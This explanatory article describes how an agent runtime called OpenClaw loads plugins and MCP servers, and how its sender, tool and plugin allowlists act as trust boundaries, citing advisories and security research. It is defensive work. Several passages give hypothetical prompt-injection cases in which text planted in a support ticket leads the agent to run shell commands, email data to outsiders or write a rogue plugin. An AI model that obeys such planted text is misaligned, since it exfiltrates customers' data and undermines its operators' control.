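# Third-party plugins and allowlists as a trust boundary for AI agents' messaging and tool connections

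## Agent runtimes, channels and the code that connects them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model only produces text. A program called the agent runtime passes it messages, carries out the tool calls it requests (such as a search, a file edit or an e-mail) and delivers its replies. Most runtimes connect to chat services and outside tools through packages of add-on code called plugins, and third parties write much of that code. A plugin allowlist is a list of the plugins a runtime may load. The operator, who installs and configures the runtime, decides what goes on it.

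OpenClaw, an open-source runtime that people host on their own machines, has unusually detailed public documentation. Its long-running process is called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each host runs one Gateway, which manages every messaging connection and is the only process there that opens a WhatsApp session. A connection between the runtime and a messaging service is called a channel. The project changed its rules several times during 2026, so the settings and defaults below are from late 2026 unless another date is given.

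Suppose a company's support team runs a Gateway on its own machine. Staff message the agent on a dedicated WhatsApp number. A plugin called "tickets" lets the agent search and update the ticket system. To email customers, the agent uses a remote server run by an email vendor. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets programs offer tools to agents. Customers never message the agent, but their words reach it through the tickets.

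### The path of one message

A staff member asks an agent on WhatsApp to check whether a customer's refund has gone out and, if it has, to tell the customer.

The message arrives through the WhatsApp plugin, which OpenClaw ships separately from its core package. The plugin relies on Baileys, an open-source library that connects to WhatsApp the way the WhatsApp Web client does. The team linked the number once by scanning a QR code. According to OpenClaw's *WhatsApp*, the resulting login is stored in a file named `creds.json` under `~/.openclaw/credentials/whatsapp/`. Anyone who copies that file may be able to pose as the linked device.

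The next step is a check on the sender. Under the default policy in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, an unknown person who messages the agent gets a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores them until the operator approves the code. The team has already approved this colleague's number, so the message goes through.

Other plugins may already run at this stage. A plugin can register hooks, which are functions that the runtime calls at fixed points. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists hooks that run when a message arrives, while the prompt is being built, before and after a tool call, and as a reply is sent. OpenClaw makes an exception for WhatsApp, whose incoming messages contain phone numbers and private content, and withholds them from the incoming-message hook unless the operator opts in.

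The runtime then assembles the model's input, including a base prompt, information about installed skills, context files and the conversation so far. It also selects which tools the model can see. According to OpenClaw's *Overview*, OpenClaw applies its tool policy before the model call, so the model does not receive the definition of a forbidden tool on that turn. The runtime sends the prompt to the model, often over the network to a provider, using a key that the Gateway keeps in a per-agent database.

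The model outputs a tool call, with a tool name and arguments, to search for the customer's ticket. The runtime checks the arguments against the tool's schema and runs the function. The function belongs to the "tickets" plugin and runs inside the Gateway process, using an API key that the team put in the plugin's configuration. The ticket, including what the customer wrote, then enters the conversation as more text for the model.

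The ticket shows a completed refund, and the model next outputs a call to the e-mail tool. The Gateway sends the request over HTTPS with an OAuth token, a revocable credential used instead of a password. The vendor's server does the rest, where the team can't see it, and this time no third-party code runs on the team's machine. Finally, the model writes a short answer to the colleague, a plugin hook has a chance to cancel it, and the WhatsApp plugin sends it.

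This errand needed four credentials: the WhatsApp login, the model key, the ticket system's key and the e-mail token. With the storage choices described above, all four are stored under `~/.openclaw`. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends permissions that let only the Gateway's operating-system account open that directory. These permissions keep out other users of the machine but not code inside the Gateway, which runs under the same account, so "tickets" could read the WhatsApp login even though it doesn't need it.

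### Plugins, bridges, MCP servers, skills and registries

People use these words loosely, and the differences that matter for security concern what executes and on whose machine.

| Component | What it is | What executes, and where | In the support team's setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plugin | A package of code that a runtime loads to gain a channel, tool or other function | Its code, inside the runtime's own process (for OpenClaw's native plugins) | "tickets" and the WhatsApp plugin |
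| Bridge | A plugin or library that connects a runtime to a messaging service, often without that service's support | Its code, wherever the plugin that contains it runs | Baileys |
| Local MCP server | A program that offers tools through MCP | Its code, as a separate process on the Gateway's host | None |
| Remote MCP server | The same, at a web address | Its code, on the machine of whoever operates it | The e-mail server |
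| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts | The model reads the text, and any scripts run wherever the runtime executes commands | Only those that come with the WhatsApp plugin |
| Registry | A catalogue from which operators install components | Nothing by itself, though installing from it can run code on the host | npm and ClawHub |

The meaning of "plugin" has changed within a few years. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) traces the history from ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. Those plugins ran entirely on the provider's servers, could do only what a typed manifest declared, and had to be reviewed before publication. An OpenClaw native plugin, by contrast, runs inside the operator's own process. OpenClaw also accepts bundles, which are packages in the layouts that Codex, Claude and Cursor use, and maps their contents onto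 its own features.

One package can contain several components. OpenClaw's *WhatsApp plugin* lists a channel, tools and skills in the WhatsApp package, so an operator who installs the package to receive messages also gets the tools and skills.

The most important distinction among MCP servers is whether they are local or remote. The Gateway launches a local server as a child process, using a command in the configuration. Running as a separate process does not necessarily isolate the server, because local servers may run with the user's own access to the system, as Li and colleagues point out. According to OpenClaw's *Transports and OAuth*, OpenClaw strips certain environment variables before launch, including `NODE_OPTIONS`. This prevents a server's configuration entry from hijacking the way the program starts, but does not limit what the program does afterwards.

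A remote server runs nothing on the host, but its operator receives every argument the agent sends. By default, OpenClaw uses one shared OAuth login per server, so the whole support team would send mail from a single account. A per-requester setting makes each sender connect their own account.

Skills look the most harmless because they are mostly prose. At startup the model sees only each skill's name and description, and it loads the full instructions when a request seems to need them. If the instructions tell it to run a bundled script, only the script's output enters the model's context, not its source code. Li and colleagues also found that where a skill runs depends on the product. The same skill file runs in a sandbox (a confined environment with limited access) on Anthropic's Claude API but can run with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent.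 The approval a user gives at installation carries over to later sessions and to later edits of the skill's text.

Plugins and skills come from registries. npm is the general registry for JavaScript packages, and ClawHub is OpenClaw's own catalogue of plugins and skills. Li and colleagues describe community marketplaces with hundreds of thousands of skill packages, and report that the major ones do not require any security review.

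### Trust boundaries and the trusted computing base

A trust boundary is the line at which code or data from a less trusted source must pass a check before it gains more power. The colleague's WhatsApp message crossed one at the sender check. The ticket text crossed another when it entered the conversation, where the check is weak because a language model cannot reliably tell a customer's sentences from its operator's instructions. Text that exploits this weakness is called prompt injection.

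The trusted computing base is all the code that must behave correctly for a system's security to hold, whether or not anyone has examined it. The support team's base therefore includes the operating system, OpenClaw's core, the WhatsApp plugin, Baileys, "tickets" and every library that these load. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises operators to treat plugins as trusted code, since they run in the Gateway's process, and to treat skill folders the same way.

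The e-mail server cannot read files on the host, so the host's safety does not depend on it as it does on "tickets". But the team relies on it to send the right message to the right customer, and its output goes to the model like any other tool result.

OpenClaw's main trust boundary surrounds the whole Gateway. Its *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, with either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another inside it. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. Anyone who can edit the files under `~/.openclaw` counts as a trusted operator.

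Several features look like security boundaries between users but are not intended to be. A session key labels a conversation and determines where messages go, but it does not authorise anything. Named operator roles are guardrails for colleagues. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the Gateway, including other people's transcripts. The maintainers do not accept this default on its own as a vulnerability. They also reject reports that show only prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. The agent can also run commands on the host without an approval prompt unless the operator tightens that setting.

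There is a good case for this blunt rule, because a single process that holds every credential could not keep hostile users apart, and promising to do so would mislead people into trying it. Operators do, however, have to know whether their own setup complies. The support team's setup does as long as only staff can message the agent. OpenClaw describes a company-shared agent like this as acceptable if it is used strictly for business, and advises running it on a dedicated machine with its own accounts and no personal logins. If the company later let customers message the same agent, they would share the staff's power over tickets and e-mail. Customers would need a separate Gateway, preferably under a separate operating-system user or on another host.

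By default, OpenClaw routes all direct messages into one shared session. This suits a single owner who moves between devices, but in a team, one person's question becomes context for the agent's answer to the next person. Setting `session.dmScope` to `per-channel-peer` gives each sender a separate conversation, but all senders still have the same authority over the agent.

### Three lists that share a name

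OpenClaw has separate allowlists for senders, tools and plugins. Each controls something different, so a gap in one remains even if the others are strict.

The sender allowlist names the people whose messages the agent will act on. In OpenClaw each channel has its own, usually under `allowFrom`, and group chats have further settings for which groups are allowed and who may trigger the agent inside them. If a stranger finds the support team's WhatsApp number and asks for the ten latest tickets, only the sender allowlist can block the request, because the "tickets" plugin is approved and its search tool is permitted.

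That check controls who can trigger the agent but doesn't limit what else the model reads. If a colleague replies to a stranger's message in a group, the model receives the quoted text by default, though OpenClaw has a separate setting, `contextVisibility`, to filter it. OpenClaw also separates permission to chat from ownership, so an allowed sender does not automatically gain the right to change configuration or approve commands, and being an owner does not grant access to a chat.

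The tool allowlist names the tools that the agent may call. Tools from MCP servers go through the same policy, according to OpenClaw's *Connect MCP servers*, and the operator can also expose only some of a server's tools. A ticket might contain an instruction, planted by a customer, to run a shell command. If a trusted colleague asks the agent to summarize the ticket, the request passes the sender check and an approved plugin fetches the ticket. If the team's tool list leaves out `exec`, OpenClaw's tool for running commands, the model has no such tool to call. But if the planted text asked the agent to mail the ticket to an outsider, all three lists would let it through, because the team wants the agent to send mail.

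The plugin allowlist, `plugins.allow` in OpenClaw, lists the plugins that may load. An engineer might copy a trial plugin into the Gateway's plugin folder and forget about it, and that plugin might collect credentials as soon as it starts. This involves no message or tool call, so the sender and tool allowlists cannot stop it. When `plugins.allow` has entries, OpenClaw loads only the plugins listed there, whatever the tool allowlist contains, so the forgotten plugin does not run.

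In their threat model, OpenClaw's maintainers summarise their defences as "Identity first", "Scope next" and "Model last": decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assume that someone will manipulate the model. The sender and tool lists fit that order. Plugins come before all three steps, because the code that receives a message has to load before there is a sender to identify.

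Whether the sender list works can depend on the channel. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) describes an early 2026 flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.22 with the optional plugin for BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. If the operator left `allowFrom` empty, the pairing and allowlist restrictions had no effect, and strangers could send the agent direct messages. The support team's "tickets" plugin handles no incoming messages, but once loaded it runs in the same process that enforces the sender and tool lists.

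## How a plugin allowlist decides what gets loaded

An operator who distrusts a plugin has to stop it before it loads. OpenClaw decides which plugins to load when the Gateway starts, and again when someone changes the plugin configuration. The procedure below takes the sequence of operations from OpenClaw's *Plugin load pipeline and registry* (as of 26 October 2026), and the search order and the rules for enabling plugins from its *Plugins* (as of 30 May 2026).

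### From a folder to running code

If the operator has set `plugins.enabled` to `false`, OpenClaw skips the whole procedure and loads no plugins. Otherwise:

1. OpenClaw searches four places, in this order: any paths in `plugins.load.paths`; the agent's workspace (the directory the agent works in), under `.openclaw/extensions`; the Gateway-wide plugin folders, which hold installed plugins; and the plugins bundled with OpenClaw. If two candidates have the same id, the first match wins.
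2. It reads each candidate's manifest, `openclaw.plugin.json`, which contains the plugin's id, the channels and skills it offers and the format of its settings. This runs none of the plugin's code.
3. It rejects a candidate whose starting file lies outside the plugin's own directory, or whose directory any user of the machine can write to. It also rejects a non-bundled plugin whose files belong to anyone except root or the account that runs the Gateway.
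4. It reads the operator's policy: the allow and deny lists, the settings for individual plugins, and the choice of plugin for each "slot" (a role, such as memory, that only one plugin can fill).
5. It excludes every id in `plugins.deny`, even if `plugins.allow` has the same id. If `plugins.allow` has any entries, it excludes every id that is missing from them. It also excludes any plugin whose own entry contains `enabled: false`.
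6. It applies defaults to the rest. Workspace plugins stay off unless the operator explicitly enables them. Bundled plugins follow a built-in set of defaults, and OpenClaw turns on some of the others when the configuration mentions something they provide, such as a channel. Choosing a plugin for a slot can also turn it on.
7. It imports the code of the enabled plugins into the Gateway process.
8. It calls each plugin's `register` function, through which the plugin adds its tools, channels and hooks to a central table. The rest of the runtime reads that table. (OpenClaw calls it the plugin registry, but it has nothing to do with catalogues such as npm.)

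The path and ownership checks protect against other accounts on the same machine. If any user can write to a plugin's directory, any user can swap the code after the operator has approved it. The checks don't protect against files that the Gateway's own account created. For bundled plugins, OpenClaw skips the ownership check and tries to repair a world-writable directory before rejecting it, because global npm installs sometimes leave directories in that state.

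Most operators will probably find the ownership check a nuisance. The official Docker image runs as user 1000, so if the plugin files on the host belong to another ordinary user, OpenClaw blocks them with a message about "suspicious ownership". The documented fix is to correct the files' owner, not to change the plugin configuration.

Plugin discovery became stricter during the year. In May, a single loose TypeScript file in a plugin folder counted as a candidate. By 25 October, according to OpenClaw's *Install plugins*, OpenClaw skipped loose scripts in the workspace and Gateway-wide folders and considered only directories that contain a plugin package or bundle. To load a standalone file, the operator must now list its path in `plugins.load.paths`.

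An enabled plugin may not be running yet. At startup, the Gateway loads the plugins whose manifests specify startup loading. It loads others only when they are needed, for example for a command or channel they own. `openclaw plugins list` therefore shows what the saved configuration permits, which can differ from what a running Gateway has loaded.

Inspecting a plugin can also run its code. The command `openclaw plugins inspect <id>` reads only the manifest and stored records, but adding `--runtime` imports the plugin to find out what it registers. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* (25 November 2026), the runtime can also load a trusted plugin's entry code to discover its capabilities without activating the plugin. Importing a JavaScript module executes its top-level code, so the command without `--runtime` is safer for a plugin nobody has reviewed.

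### Empty and non-empty lists

In OpenClaw, an empty or absent `plugins.allow` setting does not restrict which plugins can load. If the list has at least one entry, only the plugins on it can load.

Cutting the list from two plugins to one makes the Gateway stricter, but deleting the last entry opens it to every plugin OpenClaw can find, except those that are off by default. A misspelt id is less dangerous, since a list containing only "ticket" blocks "tickets" along with everything else. Ids in these settings must be lowercase, according to OpenClaw's *Plugins CLI* (25 November 2026), although the enable and disable commands accept any capitalisation. An operator who wants no plugins at all needs to set `plugins.enabled: false`.

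OpenClaw's developers added a startup warning about the empty allowlist in the commit *fix(plugins): harden discovery trust checks*, which also introduced the path and ownership checks. bluebirdback's *Feishu QuickStart install warns* records the wording as "plugins.allow is empty; discovered non-bundled plugins may auto-load". The user had just installed the plugin for Feishu, a workplace chat service, through OpenClaw's own setup wizard. A warning about a plugin the user has just chosen and successfully installed is confusing for a newcomer. It appeared because installation adds a plugin's id to an existing allowlist but does not create one.

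Current releases may no longer print this warning. OpenClaw's plugin documentation from May, October and November 2026 does not mention it, although the May version confirms that an empty allowlist still leaves plugin loading open. Operators are better off checking the setting than relying on a warning.

Model providers and web-search providers are also plugins, and OpenClaw bundles many of them. A second setting, `plugins.bundledDiscovery`, determines whether a non-empty allowlist blocks the bundled providers it omits. New configurations default to `"allowlist"`, which blocks them. When `openclaw doctor`, the project's maintenance command, migrates an older configuration with a restrictive list, it sets the value to `"compat"`, which keeps bundled providers working as before. Two Gateways with identical lists can therefore load different plugins, so comparing them requires checking both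 settings.

The tool allowlist cannot make up for a missing plugin entry, because a plugin's tools enter the central table only when `register` runs, and it never runs for an unlisted plugin. A tool allowlist of `"*"` permits only the tools in that table, and naming a missing tool explicitly does not add it. `openclaw doctor` warns about configurations that permit a plugin's tools but not the plugin. The documentation suggests either adding the plugin's id to `plugins.allow` or removing `plugins.allow` altogether. Removing it gives up the whole restriction, so adding the id is nearly always the right choice.

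The support team can list a plugin without exposing its tools. If the team listed "tickets" but forbade all the plugin's tools, its code would still run in the Gateway.

### Ids and provenance

The entries in `plugins.allow` are plugin ids, which plugin writers choose and declare in each plugin's manifest. An id is separate from the npm package name and does not identify the publisher, version or registry. According to the spring 2026 documentation, of which openskynet has a copy, `plugins.allow` "trusts plugin ids" and not the source of the code, and a workspace plugin can shadow a bundled one with the same id. This is convenient for a developer testing a patched copy, but it also means that an operator who approves "tickets" approves any code that OpenClaw finds first under that id.

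Code blocked by a deny entry can get past it under a new id, because the entry blocks only one id. An allowlist blocks every id it doesn't list, so unwanted code has to take a listed id and sit in a place that OpenClaw searches early. That is harder to do by accident, but not hard for someone who can write to the workspace.

OpenClaw later began to consider the provenance of its official plugins. By 25 October 2026, a local copy that the operator selects through `plugins.load.paths` no longer inherits the trust that OpenClaw gives the official package of the same name, even with the `--force` flag. Some channels need this trust, for example to use the durable queue that stores incoming messages. If the copy lacks it, OpenClaw blocks the channel, does not retry, and shows the reason in `openclaw doctor`. The operator can fix this by installing the official package, removing the local path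 and restarting the channel. OpenClaw also asks the operator to approve the declared capabilities of a local copy, but not those of a verified official plugin.

These rules do not change how the allowlist matches plugins. A local plugin with the id "whatsapp" still matches a "whatsapp" entry, and its lack of trust matters only afterwards. A third-party plugin such as "tickets" has no official package to compare with, so this rule does not help the team tell two copies apart. According to the October documentation, OpenClaw also rejects conflicting ids from different workspaces, but a clash between a workspace copy and an installed package is a different situation.

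### Four plugins under three configurations

Suppose that OpenClaw finds four plugins on the support team's Gateway:

- "whatsapp", bundled with the release. (By late 2026 OpenClaw ships it as a separate package, but a bundled copy makes the example simpler.)
- "tickets", which the team reviewed and installed from npm.
- A second "tickets" in the agent's workspace, left behind by a developer who was testing a patch.
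- "mail-logger", the trial plugin that an engineer copied into the Gateway-wide folder and forgot.

The team has configured the WhatsApp channel and installed the npm copy of "tickets" in the usual way, which also enables the "tickets" id. Under the May rules, the outcome is as follows.

| Plugin | No allowlist | `allow: ["whatsapp", "tickets"]` | Same allowlist, plus `deny: ["tickets"]` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
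| "whatsapp" (bundled) | Loads, because the team configured its channel | Loads | Loads |
| "tickets" (npm) | Does not load: the workspace copy comes first | Does not load, for the same reason | Does not load |
| "tickets" (workspace) | Loads | Loads | Does not load |
| "mail-logger" | Loads | Does not load | Does not load |

The allowlist keeps out "mail-logger", which is probably why the team wrote it. It doesn't keep out the workspace copy of "tickets", so the team ends up running code it never reviewed. Workspace plugins are off by default, but OpenClaw stores the enabled setting under the plugin's id. Installing the npm copy enabled "tickets", and the workspace copy has the same id and comes earlier in the search.

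The deny entry blocks both copies, and neither list can be set to allow the npm copy but not the workspace copy. The team has to delete the workspace copy or add the reviewed version's path to `plugins.load.paths`, which OpenClaw searches first.

If the team had installed the npm copy without enabling it, and had no allowlist, the workspace copy would come first but stay disabled. The documentation does not specify whether the npm copy would load instead, so a team should check the result on its own version. Running `openclaw plugins list --enabled --verbose` shows where each enabled plugin came from.

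A deny list alone would be a poor substitute for an allowlist. Without an allowlist, `deny: ["mail-logger"]` blocks only that plugin, so a plugin in another forgotten folder would still load.

The two-entry list is also too short for a Gateway with a new configuration. If the team's model comes through the bundled "anthropic" or "openai" plugin, the list blocks that plugin and the agent loses its model. The team would have to add the provider's id and the ids of any other bundled plugins it relies on, such as the browser. An operator in a hurry may be tempted to delete the list instead.

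A second "tickets" plugin could come from the agent as well as from a developer's leftover files, because the agent normally writes files in the workspace. If text planted in a ticket misled the agent into creating a plugin folder there, the files would belong to the Gateway's own account and pass the ownership check. Whether the agent can write to `.openclaw/extensions` inside its workspace therefore matters even for a team that never develops plugins.

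### Who can change the list

According to OpenClaw's documentation of 4 May 2026, `openclaw plugins install` adds the new plugin's id to `plugins.allow` if that list already exists. It also removes the id from `plugins.deny` if it is there, so that the plugin can load after a restart. A deny entry is therefore a weak way to record that a plugin was reviewed and rejected, because a colleague who doesn't know about the decision can reverse it by installing the plugin.

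By October the command had a `--no-enable` option. With it, OpenClaw installs and records the plugin without changing either list, enabling the plugin's entry or giving the plugin a slot. A plugin that was already on stays on. OpenClaw recommends the option where "configuration already owns plugin activation", which would fit a team that keeps its settings in version control and wants a colleague to review every change to the list.

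`openclaw plugins enable` is stricter than the install command. It respects the deny list and a restrictive allowlist whether or not the Gateway is running, and accepting a plugin's capabilities does not add it to the allowlist. OpenClaw makes one exception, for the ClickClack plugin. If `enable` refuses a plugin, the operator has to change the policy first, whereas a normal installation makes that change without a separate request.

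If the operator turns on `commands.plugins`, an owner can also install and enable plugins by sending the agent a message. Only owners can use the enable and disable commands, but anyone who takes over an owner's WhatsApp account can use them too.

Two security advisories from spring 2026 show how such a route can go wrong, though both concern sender allowlists and not the plugin list. GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026), dated 30 March, covers programs that connect to the Gateway with limited permissions. Changing the configuration directly requires the `operator.admin` permission, while a client with `operator.write` may only do things such as send chat messages. But a chat message can contain a command, and the `/allowlist` command wrote to the configuration without checking the client's permission again. A client with write permission could therefore change who was allowed to message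 the agent, in direct chats and in groups. The maintainers had already added an administrator check to `/config` and `/plugins` but had missed `/allowlist`. They fixed it in version 2026.3.24.

GitLab's *GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v* (2026), dated 9 April, describes a narrower flaw that let a non-owner with permission to chat try to change the sender allowlist of a different channel. GitLab rates its severity 3.3 out of 10, and version 2026.4.8 fixes it.

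The two advisories are relevant to `plugins.allow` because the plugin list is in the same configuration, though neither describes a way to change the list. People and programs can reach that configuration through the command line, the Gateway's interface, chat commands and a text editor. Each route needs its own permission check, and the developers forgot one of those checks.

Anyone who can write to the configuration controls the allowlist, because no permission check applies to edits made in a text editor. The configuration includes any separate file that the main file pulls in with `$include`. OpenClaw's own commands write plugin changes through to such a file, so protecting only `openclaw.json` may leave the allowlist exposed.

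The agent may be able to write there too, because outside a sandbox its commands run under the Gateway's account. A plugin that has already loaded has the same access and could add others. The allowlist can keep an unlisted plugin from loading, but it doesn't restrict code that is already running.

### Code that runs before the check

A correct allowlist can't stop plugin code that runs before OpenClaw checks the list. Early OpenClaw versions had a related flaw. According to GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026), dated 13 March, they found and loaded plugins from the current workspace without requiring the user to install or trust them first. Someone could publish a code repository containing a plugin, which would run as soon as a user cloned the repository and started OpenClaw there. OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and lists all versions before 2026.3.12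 as affected. In the May documentation, workspace plugins are off by default, and OpenClaw advises treating them as development code, not production code.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked for faults of this kind in OpenClaw's own source code. Most earlier work had examined the model's behaviour or the skills that people install, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the runtime between them can still be faulty when both are sound. One of their examples is "a loader that runs setup hooks before allow-listing". Reviewing the plugin would not reveal that fault, because the error is in the loader and the plugin may be harmless. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not count real cases.

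Their tool, CLAWAUDIT, is a set of rules for static analysis, which searches source code for risky patterns without running it. They wrote 47 rules for Semgrep, a program that matches code against templates, and 30 queries for CodeQL, which turns a program into a database and can look further through the code for a missing check. To develop and test the rules, they collected all 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They could recover the code from before the fix for 446 of these. They derived the rules from the 229 advisories published before 1 April and ran the finished rules once on the remaining 217.

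Semgrep's standard rules flagged 21.7% of those later advisories, and CodeQL's flagged 13.8%. Adding the CLAWAUDIT rules raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The counting method is generous, because an advisory counts as detected if the tool reports anything in a file that the fix changed, even a different problem. The comparison between rule sets is still informative, since the same method applies to all of them.

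The results on live code were much weaker. On OpenClaw's source code of 5 June, the two sets of rules produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. Zhang and colleagues had one reviewer check 25 findings from each set, and only three in each sample (12%) were genuine. A team could use CLAWAUDIT to decide which files to read first, but blocking a release on its output would mean sorting through thousands of false alarms.

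Authorization bypass was the largest class in the collection, with 77 of the 446 advisories, so the project most often had to repair the code that decides who may do what. An allowlist depends on such code, and a team that keeps a careful list on an old version of OpenClaw may be relying on a check with a published vulnerability.

The other result concerns the 16 incomplete denylists. Even with the new rules, Semgrep flagged 37.5% of them and CodeQL 50%, among the weakest results for any class. Zhang and colleagues explain that a list with a missing entry looks the same as a correct one, and only somebody who knows what should be on it can see the gap. The same presumably holds for an operator's own `plugins.allow`. A scanner can check that the list is not empty, but not whether the team meant to approve "tickets".

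It is also hard to tell with static rules whether a check comes before the first side effect, because the order can depend on how the program runs. Zhang and colleagues propose recording permission decisions, file access and network connections while the agent works. A team can do a small version of this by writing a harmless plugin that adds a line to a file as soon as it is imported, leaving the plugin off the allowlist, and restarting the Gateway. If the line appears, OpenClaw ran the plugin's code even though the plugin wasn't on the list.

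## What an approved plugin can do, and how isolation limits it

### Inside the Gateway process

Once OpenClaw loads "tickets", the plugin's code runs inside the Gateway's process. An operating system grants access to files and network connections by account and process, not by JavaScript module within a program. If "tickets" opens the WhatsApp login file, the request looks the same as one from the WhatsApp plugin. According to OpenClaw's architecture reference (25 November 2026), native plugins run without a sandbox, and a loaded one has the same process-level trust boundary as core code.

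A few ordinary lines of code in "tickets" could therefore read every file the Gateway's account can read, copy keys from environment variables, start other programs and send the results to any server the machine can reach. The plugin wouldn't have to register anything with OpenClaw to do this. OpenClaw classifies loaded plugins by what they register, and `openclaw plugins inspect` shows that classification, such as hooks only or a single model service. A copy of "tickets" that stole the login on import would still appear as a plugin with a few ticket tools.

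Registration gives plugins further access, and some honest plugins need each kind. A channel plugin handles every message on its channel, in both directions. A plugin that connects a model provider handles the requests that carry the agent's prompts. Plugins can also register middleware, which transforms a tool's result before the model reads it, and "trusted tool policies", which run before a tool call. According to OpenClaw's *Manifest capability fields* (7 September 2026), an operator-installed plugin must declare its middleware and trusted tool policies in its manifest, and the operator must have explicitly enabled the plugin. The middleware declaration lists agent runtimes rather than tools, so "tickets" could presumably alter results from tools it doesn't own.

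A plugin's manifest can add its tools to OpenClaw's built-in tool profiles, which give agents a default set of tools. If a team relies on a profile alone, a new plugin may widen its agents' access. The operator's own allow and deny rules still take precedence.

Under OpenClaw's rules of 30 May 2026, a plugin from outside the release receives conversation hooks such as `llm_input` and `llm_output` only if the operator sets `allowConversationAccess` for it. Leaving this off makes sense for "tickets", which doesn't need to see every exchange, and it reduces what a bug in the plugin could leak. But the setting controls only what OpenClaw passes to the plugin. Malicious code running in the same process, under the account that stores the conversations, can reach them in other ways.

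Approval is therefore all or nothing. An entry in `plugins.allow` cannot let "tickets" call the ticket system while denying it access to the rest of the disk. Approval also doesn't protect plugins from one another, so the WhatsApp login is only as safe as the least secure plugin on the Gateway.

### OpenClaw's policy on trusted plugins

OpenClaw's maintainers accept this consequence. According to a mirrored copy of their security policy, plugins belong to a gateway's trusted computing base, and installing or enabling one gives it the same trust as local code on the host. The maintainers expect plugins to read files and environment variables and to run host commands. A vulnerability report has to show that someone got past a boundary, for example by loading a plugin without authentication, bypassing the allowlist or escaping a sandbox. Malicious behaviour by a plugin the operator chose to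 install is not enough.

GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (3 March 2026) applies the rule to one function that plugins use to run commands, `runtime.system.runCommandWithTimeout`. The advisory's title places that ability inside the trusted plugin boundary.

The maintainers do treat failures of the boundary itself as serious, such as the flaw that ran plugins from a freshly cloned repository. Another, CVE-2026-28447, let the installer write files outside the plugin folder, perhaps over OpenClaw's own state. OSV (2026) rates it high and lists version 2026.2.1 as the fix, which checks plugin ids and keeps the installation folder inside its proper parent. The policy doesn't clearly cover this case, because the operator had chosen to install the plugin and so, in the policy's terms, already trusted it. Fixing it was still right, because operators don't expect OpenClaw's installer to overwrite unrelated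 files before the plugin has even run.

The maintainers do not extend the same trust to the language model. An advisory of 5 May 2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, concerns a guard that limits which configuration changes an agent can make. Only an owner could reach the vulnerable entry point, yet OSV (2026) records a severity of high, on the grounds that the model is "not a trusted principal". The maintainers treat it as a vulnerability when planted text causes the model to bypass that guard and change a protected setting, but they consider OpenClaw to be working as intended when "tickets" edits the same setting in the configuration file.

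The policy is defensible for the same reason as the rule of one trust boundary per Gateway. The maintainers could patch a faulty allowlist check, but they could not stop a module from reading a file while it shares a process and an account with the Gateway. "Trusted" here describes the power a plugin has after approval, not whether anyone has good reason to trust its publisher. This is a disadvantage for operators, who must give a stranger's plugin the same power as any other approved plugin even if they only want it to search tickets.

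### The argument for tool integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that an agent should do exactly what the user meant, just as a correct compiler produces a program that behaves as the source code prescribes. They trace failures to untrusted data that the agent reads and untrusted tools that it runs. Three of their four conditions deal with the data. Instructions must come from the user, sensitive data must not flow to unauthorised places, and irrelevant text must not sway the agent's judgement.

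The condition for tools, tool integrity, requires every skill, plugin or script to stay within its declared interface and documented behaviour. The system must prevent hidden side effects, such as reading unrelated files, contacting undisclosed servers, changing stored data outside the component's scope or running extra commands. For example, the "tickets" plugin could search for a ticket, but the system would stop it from opening the WhatsApp login during the search.

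Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are enough because, at each step, an agent reasons about data, builds a tool call, or executes one, and each condition blocks a way of corrupting one of those operations. This is why defences against prompt injection don't help with a bad plugin. Even if the model picks the right tool with the right arguments, the tool can do something else as well. The six general-purpose agent defences they examined all assume honest tools. Five defences built for OpenClaw address tool integrity, but only partially.

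They consider the objection that tool integrity is too strong for practical systems. They answer that it is meant as a target, and compare it to formal verification, which defines correctness for whole programs even though large ones are still hard to prove correct. That is a fair reply, but tool integrity has other difficulties, which show up when it is applied to "tickets".

Someone has to write down what the plugin is supposed to do. A description like "Searches and updates tickets" leaves unclear whether it may keep a cache on disk or send crash reports to its publisher. Even a precise description can include unacceptable behaviour. If the documentation states that "tickets" uploads every ticket to the publisher for analytics, a version that does so has perfect tool integrity, but the team should still refuse it.

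Some hidden behaviour also uses only permitted actions. "Tickets" must be able to write to the ticket system, so it could copy one customer's details into a ticket that another customer can read. Qu and colleagues accept that a sandbox cannot stop unintended actions within the permissions it grants, and that static analysis can miss code that is obfuscated or depends on context. They suggest running tools in an instrumented environment and comparing the tools' actual behaviour with their declared behaviour. This would catch a plugin only if it misbehaves during the test.

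The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenClaw's policy accurately describes what its process can enforce, and it works well for sorting vulnerability reports. Tool integrity is the better standard for deciding how to run a component, because it shows how much protection a team gives up by loading the "tickets" plugin in-process. An allowlist entry can't restore that protection, so something outside the plugin has to confine it.

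### What capability consent does

OpenClaw's capability consent, in which the operator accepts a plugin's capabilities, at first looks like a step towards tool integrity. In the `contracts` block of the manifest, the plugin's author lists what it will provide, including its tool names, any model or speech services, and any middleware or trusted tool policies.

According to OpenClaw's installation documentation (25 October 2026), the operator must accept the requested capabilities before the installation commits, unless OpenClaw can reuse a valid earlier acceptance. Someone who has reviewed the request can accept it by passing `--accept-capabilities` on the command line. By 25 November the `install`, `enable` and `reload` commands all took that option. The `--force` option confirms an unusual source or overwrites an existing copy, but it doesn't accept capabilities.

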